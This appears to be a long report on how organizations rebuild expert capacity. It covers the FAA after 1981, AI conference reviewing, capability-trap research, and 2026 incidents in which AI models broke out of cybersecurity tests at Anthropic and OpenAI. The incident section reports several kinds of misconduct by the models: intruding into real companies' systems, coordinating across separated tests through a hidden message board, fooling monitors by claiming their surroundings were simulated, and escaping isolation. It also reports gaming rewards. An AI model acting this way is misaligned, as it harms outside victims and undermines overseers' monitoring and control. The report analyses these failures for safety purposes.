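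Before the strike, a controller needed four to five years on average to become fully qualified. The government then waived its rules on how long employees must spend in each pay grade, which roughly halved the minimum time. Controllers still took about three years on average at the centres, about two and a half at the busiest airports, and slightly over one at the smallest. A recruit who arrived at a centre in early 1982 could therefore expect to qualify fully in about 1985.

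Instructors were scarce from the start. The system took in 3,416 trainees in 1982, compared with 701 in 1980. If GAO's lower count is right, there was one new trainee for every fully qualified controller who remained. Trainees also had to compete for practice time in the simulation laboratories. GAO found that some trainees were learning from other trainees. One controller who had been fully qualified for only eight months was teaching a second student but felt unready to teach anyone.

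Trainees were more likely to qualify after the hiring rush. Among those who left the academy between 1982 and 1984 to train at a centre, 63% to 66% became fully qualified there. For the classes of 1989 to 1991, the rate was 80% to 83%. Carol Manning, who wrote the chapter on field training in Broach's volume, suggests that instructors had more time for each student once fewer were arriving. If so, some trainees failed because the FAA hired so many people at once. But the FAA also changed its selection process and made the training more relevant in those years, and Manning says the data are not enough to separate these causes.

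More pay did little to help the facilities with the worst shortages. In 1989 the FAA began offering bonuses of up to 20% of salary at nine facilities in expensive cities. By September 1990 eight of the nine had slightly more staff, but 45% of the people added were new recruits. Only two of the approach-control facilities had gained experienced controllers, a total of 17. Some of the experienced controllers came from other understaffed facilities. Of the 14 who transferred to the New York approach-control facility, eight left the nearby towers at Kennedy and La Guardia airports. Controllers who change facilities also have to complete training for the new one, because the work depends on knowing the local airspace.

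The rebuilding also left many controllers close in age. By April 1996, 88% had joined since the strike, and 63% were in their thirties. Researchers in Broach's volume projected that the largest wave of controllers would become eligible to retire between about 2015 and 2017. An employer that replaces most of its experts within a few years may later lose many of the replacements over a similarly short period.

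### The controllers who could not return

The former controllers were the people best able to fill the gap, but a presidential directive barred the FAA from rehiring them. In 1986 some members of Congress proposed rehiring at least 500 a year for two years. GAO noted that nobody knew how many wanted to return or how long it would take to retrain and recertify them. Later that year, GAO surveyed the existing workforce and found that over 60% of controllers, supervisors and other staff opposed rehiring, as did 85% of managers at the largest facilities.

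President Clinton opened the way for the fired controllers to return in August 1993. More than 5,000 applied within six weeks, despite twelve years away. GAO says that rehiring began in 1995, by which time the FAA had little need for them. We can't know how quickly they would have regained their skills in the early 1980s, but many would have had recent experience in the same facilities. The recovery time after 1981 therefore partly reflects a political decision, and we can't infer from it how long an employer needs to restore its expertise if its former staff are free to return.

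In 1988, when the armed forces were shrinking, the FAA also hired about 600 military controllers and sent them directly to facility training, without the academy course. In the same period it cut the average time to hire a beginner from 18 months to about six weeks. The faster hiring came too late to affect most of the recovery, but it suggests that some of the early delay was administrative.

### Reviewers and area chairs at AI conferences

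AI research has a similar division between junior and senior work. Much of the field publishes at conferences, including the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Reviewers assess submitted papers individually. Area chairs weigh these assessments, try to reconcile conflicting ones, and help decide which papers to accept. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* compiles the numbers of reviewers and area chairs from the conferences' records.

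| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 | Change | NeurIPS 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | +59.8% | 15,671 | 21,575 | +37.7% |
| Reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | +104.7% | 13,640 | 20,518 | +50.4% |
| Area chairs | 624 | 823 | +31.9% | 1,393 | 1,663 | +19.4% |
| Submissions per area chair | 11.6 | 14.1 | +21% | 11.2 | 13.0 | +15% |

At both conferences, the number of reviewers grew faster than submissions, and the number of area chairs grew more slowly. ICLR would have needed about 1,000 area chairs in 2025 to keep the previous year's ratio, some 170 more than it had. Its reviewer pool grew so quickly partly because 2025 was the first year of its "reciprocal reviewing" rule, which requires authors who submit papers to review other people's, so a rise in submissions brings in more reviewers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*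 points out that the rule did not cover area chairs.

These figures are weaker evidence of a bottleneck than the FAA's. The total number of area chairs had not fallen, and the organizers may have chosen to give each of them more papers. The lists of names also don't record how many hours people worked or whether decisions became better or worse. A conference could test the quality of its decisions by sending a sample of papers to two separate committees every year and checking how often they agree, though both committees can make the same mistake.

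Still, both cases are a reason to count junior and senior people separately. The FAA had more trainees than ever while it was short of people qualified to supervise them, and ICLR doubled its reviewers while each area chair had more papers to judge. An AI testing institute that loses half its staff could hire twenty graduates within a few months and still depend on the same three people to decide whether a suspicious result is real. The larger junior group may eventually help, since some new reviewers will become area chairs if they stay in the field.

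### How AI review differs from air traffic control

Controllers had a fairly fixed task. Knowledge of an area stayed useful for years, and the FAA could certify exactly which positions each controller could work. People who review AI systems have no comparable certification, and they have to keep learning as models and methods of attack change. Their expertise may therefore go out of date while an organization is rebuilding it. But newcomers may have less to learn if much of what the veterans know is already obsolete.

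The FAA was also a single employer that hired, trained and certified its own controllers, whereas AI reviewers can move between developers, universities, government institutes and private evaluators. An institute that loses its staff may be able to hire experienced replacements immediately, and the field may have lost nobody. But if there are few experts, one organization's quick rehiring can leave another short of staff, as happened with the towers around New York.

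AI organizations face no general legal bar to rehiring people who leave, so they can offer former reviewers their jobs back or pay them to train their successors. The FAA's recovery time therefore probably overstates how long recovery would take for an AI organization that parts with its staff on good terms.

The FAA could order a cut in flights while it trained replacements, and the Flight Safety Foundation thought safety had held up under those restrictions. A conference can similarly limit the number of papers it accepts for review, but an outside evaluator usually cannot make developers release fewer models while it rebuilds its team.

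## How overloaded organizations lose the capacity to improve

An organization can lose capacity even if all its staff stay. People who have fallen behind often save time by skipping maintenance and training, which keeps output up for a while but lowers it later. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, call this the capability trap. They developed the idea from more than a dozen case studies in industries such as semiconductors, oil and car making.

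### How pressure erodes capability

Repenning and Sterman treat output as the hours people spend producing multiplied by the capability of their process, which is roughly how much usable work they get done per hour. Capability is a stock that grows through maintenance, training and better procedures, and declines as machines wear out and designs become obsolete.

Suppose a machine operator works 40 hours a week. She spends 32 hours producing, at one unit an hour, and the other eight on maintenance and training. Her manager now wants 36 units a week. She can work overtime for a while, but eventually she moves four hours from maintenance to production. Output rises to 36 at once, because the machine is still in good condition from earlier maintenance. Over the following months it breaks down more often. If her output per hour falls by a fifth, she makes 28.8 units a week, fewer than the 32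 she made originally. She is now more than seven units short of the target, up from four, so the manager pushes harder and she gives up more maintenance.

The same process can also help an organization improve. A team that improves its methods can meet its targets in fewer hours and spend the hours saved on further improvement. But Landry and Sterman, in *The Capability Trap*, argue that decline is more likely. When time is short, extra hours of production must come out of improvement. The hours that improvement saves go back into it only if managers choose to reinvest them, and managers can instead cut staff or raise targets.

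### Why managers misread the early gain

Managers see output rise soon after they apply pressure, but they rarely see where the extra hours came from. Repenning and Sterman describe a manager who needs six more productive hours per person each week. Employees gain two by taking shorter breaks and four by cutting training and maintenance. The manager concludes from the gain that employees had been wasting six hours a week, three times the true figure. When output falls months later, the manager is likely to assume that employees have become lazy again and to push harder.

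Employees make this mistake harder to correct by hiding their shortcuts. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes many examples from one division of an American car maker. Some supervisors kept secret stocks of half-finished parts so that their machines would always look busy. Engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule. Managers often responded by telling engineers they had less time than they really did, which led to more shortcuts.

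Output can be misleading even if nobody hides anything. Suppose a factory's equipment develops five new faults a month and the staff fix eight. If they cut back and fix only six, the number of faults still falls, so the cut looks harmless. If they cut back again and fix four, faults accumulate, but months may pass before enough products are defective for anyone to notice. By then, staff, products and suppliers may have changed too, and managers are unlikely to blame a decision they made the previous year.

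Promotions can make the problem permanent. Companies in the trap promote people who rescue late projects because they depend on them, while people who prevent crises have little evidence of what they achieved. Once promoted, the rescuers tend to favour others who work the same way.

### Why output falls before it recovers

To escape the trap, the operator in the example has to spend more time on maintenance while her machine is still unreliable. If she spends 12 hours a week on it, she has 28 left for production and makes only 22.4 units, down from 28.8. Output rises as the repairs take effect. Once she can make a unit an hour again, she can go back to eight hours of maintenance and produce 32 units a week.

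A manager who judges the repair by its first few months will probably cancel it. Repenning and Sterman say that companies often abandon an improvement programme at this stage and try another one, which fails for the same reason.

The delay varies greatly between processes. Repenning and Sterman cite research by Schneiderman (1988), who measured how long organizations took to halve the number of defects in a process. Simple processes, such as running a machine tool, often took less than a year, while complex ones, such as developing a new product, took several years or more.

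Repenning and Sterman's study of the car maker's division suggests that this difference can decide whether an improvement programme succeeds. The same executive led two programmes there, and the researchers interviewed 56 people about them. The first aimed to cut the time a product spent in the factory. The pilot plant more than halved this time in the first year, and between 1988 and 1995 the division's average fell from about 15 days to less than one. The factories stored fewer half-finished goods, which freed enough space for the company to cancel two of five planned new facilities.

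The second programme aimed to increase product development output by 50% in two years. It required engineers to learn new software, document their designs so that others could reuse them, and pass formal reviews, on top of their existing work. Under deadline pressure, the engineers on the pilot projects dropped much of the new method. None of the engineers Repenning and Sterman interviewed believed the programme had materially changed their job. Managers blamed a lack of discipline.

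Repenning and Sterman attribute the different outcomes mainly to delay. The factories never took more than a month to make a product, so the executive had to defend the first programme for only a few months before it showed results. Developing a new product took over three years. But the second programme had other problems too, and might have failed even if its benefits had come sooner. Engineers on the pilot projects initially lacked computers powerful enough for the new software, and the rest of the organization couldn't read the files it produced.

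### Two software teams at one company

*Capability erosion dynamics* (Rahmandad and Repenning, 2016) examines two software development organizations whose capabilities diverged despite similar organizational and technological settings. It uses a simulation to explain how well-intentioned managers could overload a team. *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, an earlier paper by Rahmandad, appears to cover the same two cases and describes the fieldwork and an early version of the model.

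Both teams worked for a technology company with more than 16,000 employees. The research included 70 interviews over three months, 20 later interviews and a group session with 26 experienced staff. One team, which Rahmandad calls Alpha, had about 150 people and made software for managing customer relations. Its first releases led the market, but for two years its work had been late and of poor quality. The other, Beta, had more than 80 people and consistently delivered good work on time, apart from two releases that had to wait for a related product. Alpha spent 30% to 50% of its development resources on urgent repairs for individual customers, while Beta spent less than 10%.

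Rahmandad's simulation starts from a simple equation:

features released per month = developers × features written per developer × (1 − error rate × share of errors caught)

The last term is the fraction of work that passes testing. Testers send faulty features back to the developers to redo. In one illustration, 40% of features contain errors and testers catch 90% of them, so 64% of the work passes. Pressure makes developers write faster, by as much as 40% according to earlier research on software projects, but it also leads them to skip code reviews and make more mistakes. If they write 40% faster and more than about 60% of their features contain errors, the team releases fewer features than before the rush.

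Output therefore rises with pressure up to a point and then falls. In the simulation, a team normally receives requests for six features a month and releases all six. When requests rise to ten a month for four months, the team works faster, clears the backlog and returns to normal. When they rise to 13 a month for four months, the backlog grows past a threshold, and rushing to clear it produces more rework than finished features. Even after requests return to six a month, the team releases fewer than six, so its backlog keeps growing.

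The size of the shock that can push a team into decline depends on its normal workload. If managers ask for nearly as much as the team can produce, even a small surprise, such as the departure of a few key people, can be enough. A team with slack can absorb a larger shock, but it produces less in ordinary months.

### The adaptation trap

Managers rarely know in advance how much work a team can handle, so they keep asking for a little more until output stops rising. This is a reasonable way to find the best workload if the full effects of each increase appear quickly.

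In software, the repairs that hurried work requires come late. Customers can't report faults until they start using the released product, at least a few months later, and faults that the team has to fix in the next version create work later still. In the meantime, managers see the extra features but not the repairs to come. They may therefore choose a workload that looks ideal but that the team can't sustain once the repairs begin, which Rahmandad calls the adaptation trap. By then, the team also has a backlog of promised features, and the pressure causes further errors.

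Managers are likely to overshoot further the longer the faults take to come back and the faster they raise the workload. Waiting to see the repair work from one increase before making another would reduce the danger, but it could mean a year or more between steps. Rahmandad thinks start-ups are particularly vulnerable. A company working on its first release has no earlier customers to support, so it can develop features faster than it will be able to for the second or third, and its staff may get used to that pace.

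### How long the workload has to stay low

The simulation implies that a team past the threshold can't recover if managers only return its workload to normal. They have to cut new requests below the number the team currently completes, and keep them there until the backlog is small enough for the team to handle normal demand again. How long this takes depends on the size of the backlog and the depth of the cut.

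For example, suppose a team normally receives six requests a month but now completes only four, and its backlog is 20 requests above the threshold. The backlog grows by two requests a month. Cutting new requests to four a month only stops the growth. If managers cut them to two, the team needs ten months to get below the threshold at its current completion rate. If they accept none, it needs five. The team should recover somewhat faster than this because it completes more requests as its backlog shrinks. Once the backlog is below the threshold, managers can restore normal demand and the team will gradually clear the rest. But each month they wait before making the cut adds at least two more requests to the backlog.

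This calculation is optimistic because it includes only the backlog. Alpha also had to repair software that customers were already using, and one of its supposedly minor releases fixed over 1,000 faults and took as much work as a major one. New code is more likely to fail if it depends on faulty old code. Rahmandad says a team in this position needs to invest heavily in repairing its existing software, and that in many cases recovery may not be feasible. Postponing deadlines can also reduce the pressure, and so can adding developers once they are trained.

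### Companies that escaped

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders did, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. Its mechanics were so busy repairing breakdowns that they had little time to prevent them. A team led by Winston Ledet, an experienced manager, built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game. In a few hours, players could see costs rise and output fall before preventive maintenance paid off.

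By the end of 1992, about 1,200 employees had taken part. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. The average time between pump failures increased at both groups of plants, but faster at those that had adopted the programme. Repenning and Sterman don't say how Du Pont chose the plants, so those that joined may have had better managers or more spare time to begin with. Company-wide job cuts later limited the programme's expansion.

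Ledet then worked with British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, which introduced the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Managers had seen costs rise in the game too, and they continued. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and the average time between failures rose from 12 months to 58. Accidents and lost working hours fell to a quarter of their previous level.

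The refinery's recovery took about four years, and the company nearly ended it halfway through. In 1996 British Petroleum announced that it would close the site because it had not found a buyer at a satisfactory price. Some employees left, and Ledet thought those who remained became more committed because they had chosen to stay. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the maintenance programme and how much from the threat of closure. Another company agreed to buy the refinery in July 1998.

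Some repairs were much faster. One team at Lima took two weeks and spent $5,000 to stop the refinery burning off butane, which had been costing it $1.5 million a year. Team members had known for eight years how to solve the problem. They already had most of the equipment, and lacked only time and the belief that they could change anything. As with the endoscopists, recovery may be quicker when people have only stopped using a skill than when they have lost it.

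### How much the cases can prove

Repenning and Sterman chose the car maker's two programmes because one was a dramatic success and the other a failure, and they relied heavily on people's memories of both. They acknowledge that hindsight may have influenced these accounts and that two programmes at one company are a weak basis for general conclusions. To limit the effect of hindsight, they checked the interviews against company records and let participants correct the draft case histories.

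The software study has similar weaknesses. Rahmandad selected Alpha because it was struggling and Beta because it was doing well, but the two were less alike than a controlled comparison would require. Alpha was almost twice the size of Beta and had gone through several acquisitions and mergers. Beta's product was part of a telephone switch and included hardware. Any of these differences could have contributed to Alpha's decline.

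The simulations show that overload could have caused such a decline, but not that it did, because the researchers designed them to reproduce what they had seen in the same companies. Rahmandad's threshold also depends on his assumption that output falls when pressure becomes high enough. He defends this assumption by arguing that otherwise managers could get the most from a team by giving it an impossible amount of work, which successful companies don't seem to do.

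A better test would follow many teams from before they became overloaded. Repenning and Sterman predict that the trap is more likely when improvements take longer to pay off, when more things change in the meantime, and when staff and machines have less spare time. It would count against the theory if busy teams with slow feedback were no more likely to decline than other teams.

Rahmandad's *Why myopic policies persist* offers another explanation for neglected maintenance and training. Higher output can bring in more money to invest, which makes quick gains more valuable. Earlier models usually leave out this effect because they give an organization a fixed amount of money and time to invest. In a competitive market, a company that invests for the long term may also lose too many customers before the investment pays off. In Rahmandad's simulations, competition can force companies to put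 all their resources into short-term performance. If so, teaching managers about the capability trap would achieve little, because their decisions would already make sense for the company.

This is plausible for large investments that take years to pay off, but it doesn't explain why the Lima refinery wasted butane for eight years when two weeks' work would have stopped it. Its managers seem to have missed an opportunity to make the refinery more competitive almost immediately. Each explanation may be right in different cases.

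### From factories to safety work

Landry and Sterman note that research on the capability trap has concentrated on industrial systems, where performance depends heavily on the condition of equipment. They suggest that it also affects public services, but present their examples as a reason for further research rather than as proof. They also warn that not every downward spiral is a capability trap. If a power company loses customers, for example, it may raise prices to cover its fixed costs and so lose more customers, even if its staff and equipment are as good as ever.

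Their example closest to safety work is the Washington Metro. Its general manager from 2007 to 2010 recalled that two-thirds of the people due to attend a safety training session would not turn up, because their managers thought they were needed for something more important. A federal review in 2015 found that staff had missed or fallen behind on scheduled inspections and preventive maintenance. That January, a passenger had died from smoke inhalation after a fire trapped a train in a tunnel. Landry and Sterman link her death to a backlog of postponed maintenance, which had left ventilation shafts dirty. In March 2016, after a similar fire, a later general manager closed the whole rail system for 29 hours.

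None of these studies examined an AI safety team. A laboratory could check whether the trap affects its own team by recording how many hours its test engineers spend running tests, repairing test environments and training colleagues, and how many errors others later find in their work. If hours for repair and training fell when deadlines tightened, and errors rose some months later, the trap would be a plausible explanation. A pause in testing could then help the team recover, if managers let engineers spend it on repairs and training.

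## The 2026 testing incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their testing and training after discovering that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. Both companies published dated accounts of what followed, from which we can work out how long each took to detect an incident, stop it, resume the paused work, and fix the cause. Nearly all the dates come from the companies themselves, which had an interest in appearing quick and thorough.

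The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests. Before releasing a model, developers ask it to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They switch off the filters that normally block such requests because they want to know what the model can do. The test is safe only if the model can't attack real systems.

### Anthropic's review of its tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic then began looking for similar cases among its own Claude models on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

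All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an Israeli contractor. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. One model got into the database of a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

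The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic took about three months to detect it. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The review of 141,006 test runs missed an earlier incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

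That search makes another missed incident less likely, but it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records that an initial scan had flagged. Automated reviewers can be misled. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the harmful-package incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written that everything around it was simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the model's written reasoning was removed.

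By 31 August Anthropic had resumed its internal and external cybersecurity tests, at most 39 days after stopping them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists new conditions for outside testers. Testers must check before each evaluation that the test environment is isolated, tell the model which systems it may attack, and monitor it continuously so that they can end a run that goes too far.

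Anthropic had also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August after a pause of several weeks, but some high-risk training environments (the tasks and the software around them) still needed human review, and others needed a better automated monitor.

Anthropic revised its explanation of the cause after the tests had resumed. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been too willing to risk harm to finish a task. It found no single root cause in their training.

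Anthropic then tested several models in a simulation of the harmful-package incident. Mythos 5, the model responsible for the original incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates may not apply to real systems, since the models took such actions only when they believed, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. We also can't infer from the improvement how long a deliberate repair would take. Anthropic had not been tracking this kind of biased reasoning closely before the investigation, so the improvement seems to have come from training changes made for other reasons.

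### OpenAI's failed repair

OpenAI had warning signs almost two months before it understood what was happening. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to 12 May, when an AI agent in training left a message for other agents on a shared internal server. By 26 May, an agent had gained internet access without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the later incident did not know about the message board or its significance.

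On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the server made it fail. OpenAI's security staff opened an investigation the next day. They removed the agents' access and rebuilt the server, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had created a new message board. The staff had repaired the server without knowing that agents were using it to cooperate across tests that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

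The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and obtained a limited amount of private data over the following days. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in, and began stopping the tests that day. It linked the tests to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident. Still, a company can extend a tool it already has much faster than it can build one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)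 estimates that the extended monitoring continually requires roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored models.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned training run and much of the work on its next model, Astra, were still on hold.

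According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, 40 days after the alert, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by some weeks.

These delays include more than repair time. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. It therefore needed stronger protections than it had before the incident, and building them took up part of the delay.

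### The September pause and October restart

The August repairs did not prevent another escape. On 20 September OpenAI discovered that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It had restarted its largest run under stricter security rules less than four weeks earlier.

OpenAI's own tests had been more encouraging. On 1 September the company reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials based on the Hugging Face incident, while Astra had made no such attempts. But good behaviour in one model may not carry over to the next.

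OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its defences. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, it said the agents had found flaws that let them leave their isolated environments and reach the live internet. It also said they had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

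When OpenAI resumed training, it had models train with stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Like the FAA's cut in flights after 1981, this restriction lets work continue while a weakness remains. It reduces the harm a model can do during training but doesn't reduce the model's tendency to break rules.

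On 22 October METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

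By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It had been reviewing past activity since July, so most of these notices may concern older incidents that it was slow to find rather than new failures.

### One contractor, four developers

Irregular helps developers assess the security risks of models before release, partly by running simulated attacks. The company was founded in 2023 and has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. The problem Anthropic disclosed turned out to affect several of Irregular's clients. OpenAI announced on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test, and Meta disclosed a similar case the same week. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May.

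*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular said all four companies' cases came from the same problem and that it had told the affected developers in late July. The public therefore waited about seven weeks longer than the developers for the full list. When Martin asked Irregular in early August whether other clients were affected, the company declined to answer because its investigation was still under way (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

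Constantin argues that one badly configured test environment shows a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four separate escapes would have shown what the models can do. This correctly explains how the models got online, but Anthropic's later investigation suggests that the explanation is incomplete. The contractor's mistake gave the models access to real systems, but some of them continued their attacks despite strong evidence that the systems were real.

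Irregular seems to have fixed its part of the problem quickly. Anthropic notified it on 27 July. By 4 August, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular had paused the affected tests, added safeguards, and told OpenAI that the faults behind the incident were no longer active. Outsiders have had little chance to check this. The Record reported criticism of Irregular's public account, which examined only the incident involving a company that shared the fictional target's name and attributed the overlap to "human oversight".

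Both OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with Irregular. They may have been satisfied with its repairs, but they also had few alternatives. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, relaying a CNBC report, quotes Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the start-up Von, as saying that only a few organizations had the skills for such tests, and that METR and Apollo Research were two others. Whether clients can manage without a contractor does not settle whether the public should trust it after such a failure.

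Because four developers shared a contractor, Irregular, one mistake exposed companies to the models of all four. The arrangement also let Irregular warn the other developers within days once Anthropic had found the mistake, which is how OpenAI learned of its own incident.

### Stopping, resuming and repairing

The table separates the stages of each incident. It includes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions on the internet. The institute had given the models internet access so that they could download tools.

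| Incident | Time to detect | Time to stop | Time to resume | Repair of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tests built by Irregular | About 3 months for the April incident, 7 for the January one | Same day as the first suspicious records | At most 39 days for outside tests | Internet connection closed within about 8 days of notice to Irregular; models' behaviour only partly improved |
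| OpenAI, shared server | 40 days from first internet access to investigation | About 3 days | By 8 July | Failed by 8 July |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 days after the break-in | OpenAI began stopping tests the same day | 2 weeks for some training, 40 days for the largest run | Incomplete, as another model reached the internet in September |
| UK AI Security Institute | 3 days after the test began | About an hour | Not reported | Not reported |
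| OpenAI, September | Found on 20 September | Not reported | 11 days | Known flaws fixed; live internet access removed |

Detection took from days to months, largely depending on whether anyone was watching. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days into its test, while Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of its records afterward. Once someone recognized a problem, stopping the test took little time.

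Repair time depends on the cause. Irregular could close an unintended internet connection in days. Anthropic and OpenAI needed weeks to extend their monitoring and strengthen the isolation of their test environments. Changing a model's behaviour can take longer, because developers may not know what caused the behaviour and have to retrain and retest the model. Anthropic was still finding harmful behaviour in its newer models after it resumed testing.

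Developers can also repair a model's behaviour quickly if they notice a change early. In February Anthropic saw that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during training. The company returned to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, changed the training environments, and continued, losing three days of training. The same method would have helped little in July, when Anthropic did not yet know which part of the models' training was responsible.

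### Who has checked the companies' accounts?

Some of the OpenAI evidence has independent support. Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were involved, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. Their October report is more useful for judging the repairs, because they found weaknesses themselves and declined to vouch for fixes they had not tested.

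Anthropic's account depends more on its own records, because the victims it reached had noticed nothing. The company has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR will be able to examine records from outside the period of the known incidents, which matters because Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

The companies' claims that their new safeguards would have prevented the incidents warrant particular caution. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but it built them after learning about the three incidents it disclosed in July. A harder test would use incidents the monitors' designers had never seen. OpenAI's September exercise came closer to such a test, because its agents were free to look for new routes out, and they found several.

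### Engineers taken from other work

Anthropic's largest reported transfer of staff happened before it knew about any of the incidents. In early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work because it believed its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using many more AI agents. Some researchers also moved from model training to security and safety work, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic set conditions for each team to meet before returning to its normal work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

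Anthropic moved 150 people to repairs by postponing products its engineers were already committed to building, so their time was not slack as defined earlier. This was the reverse of the capability trap, in which managers take time from maintenance to increase output. The effort improved many of the company's defences, but Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside contractors, so the additional staff did not fix the weakness there.

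A second repair effort, in April, dealt with training environments, which Anthropic was creating faster than its staff could check. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case, and faults began to appear faster than the company could fix them. Anthropic had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized models' written reasoning, which could teach the models to hide their reasoning. Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the underlying software and its review process.

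During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they were fixed. But the company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to make this mistake, though Anthropic doesn't say workload was the reason.

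Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents. To test whether they could, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's released models did. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can produce such behaviour, but the effect is probably weaker in normal training, where a smaller share of environments is flawed.

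After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as intended). It said the effort had caused significant costs and delays to its research. It did not say how many people it moved or for how long, so we can't compare the size of its effort with Anthropic's.

Both companies could do this because they had many skilled engineers whose usual work could wait. A contractor with 35 employees has far fewer people to reassign, and if it stops testing to make repairs, its clients may have to delay their models or release them with less outside scrutiny.

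## Trust in evaluators and benchmarks

An evaluator can't restore trust in its results by moving engineers from other work, as Anthropic and OpenAI could to speed up their repairs. Psychologists have long argued that people lose this kind of trust quickly and regain it slowly, but their evidence comes mostly from surveys about nuclear power and food. AI benchmarks offer a more direct test because three prominent ones lost some or all of their usefulness on identifiable dates in 2026.

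### Slovic's asymmetry principle

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that people usually build trust slowly, but that "it can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". This became known as the asymmetry principle. To test it, he and his colleagues asked people to imagine a nuclear power plant in their community and gave them 45 invented news items about it, including one in which the plant kept good records and another in which it kept poor ones. Respondents said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much. They rated each item as though it were the only one, according to *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), the archived record of the survey.

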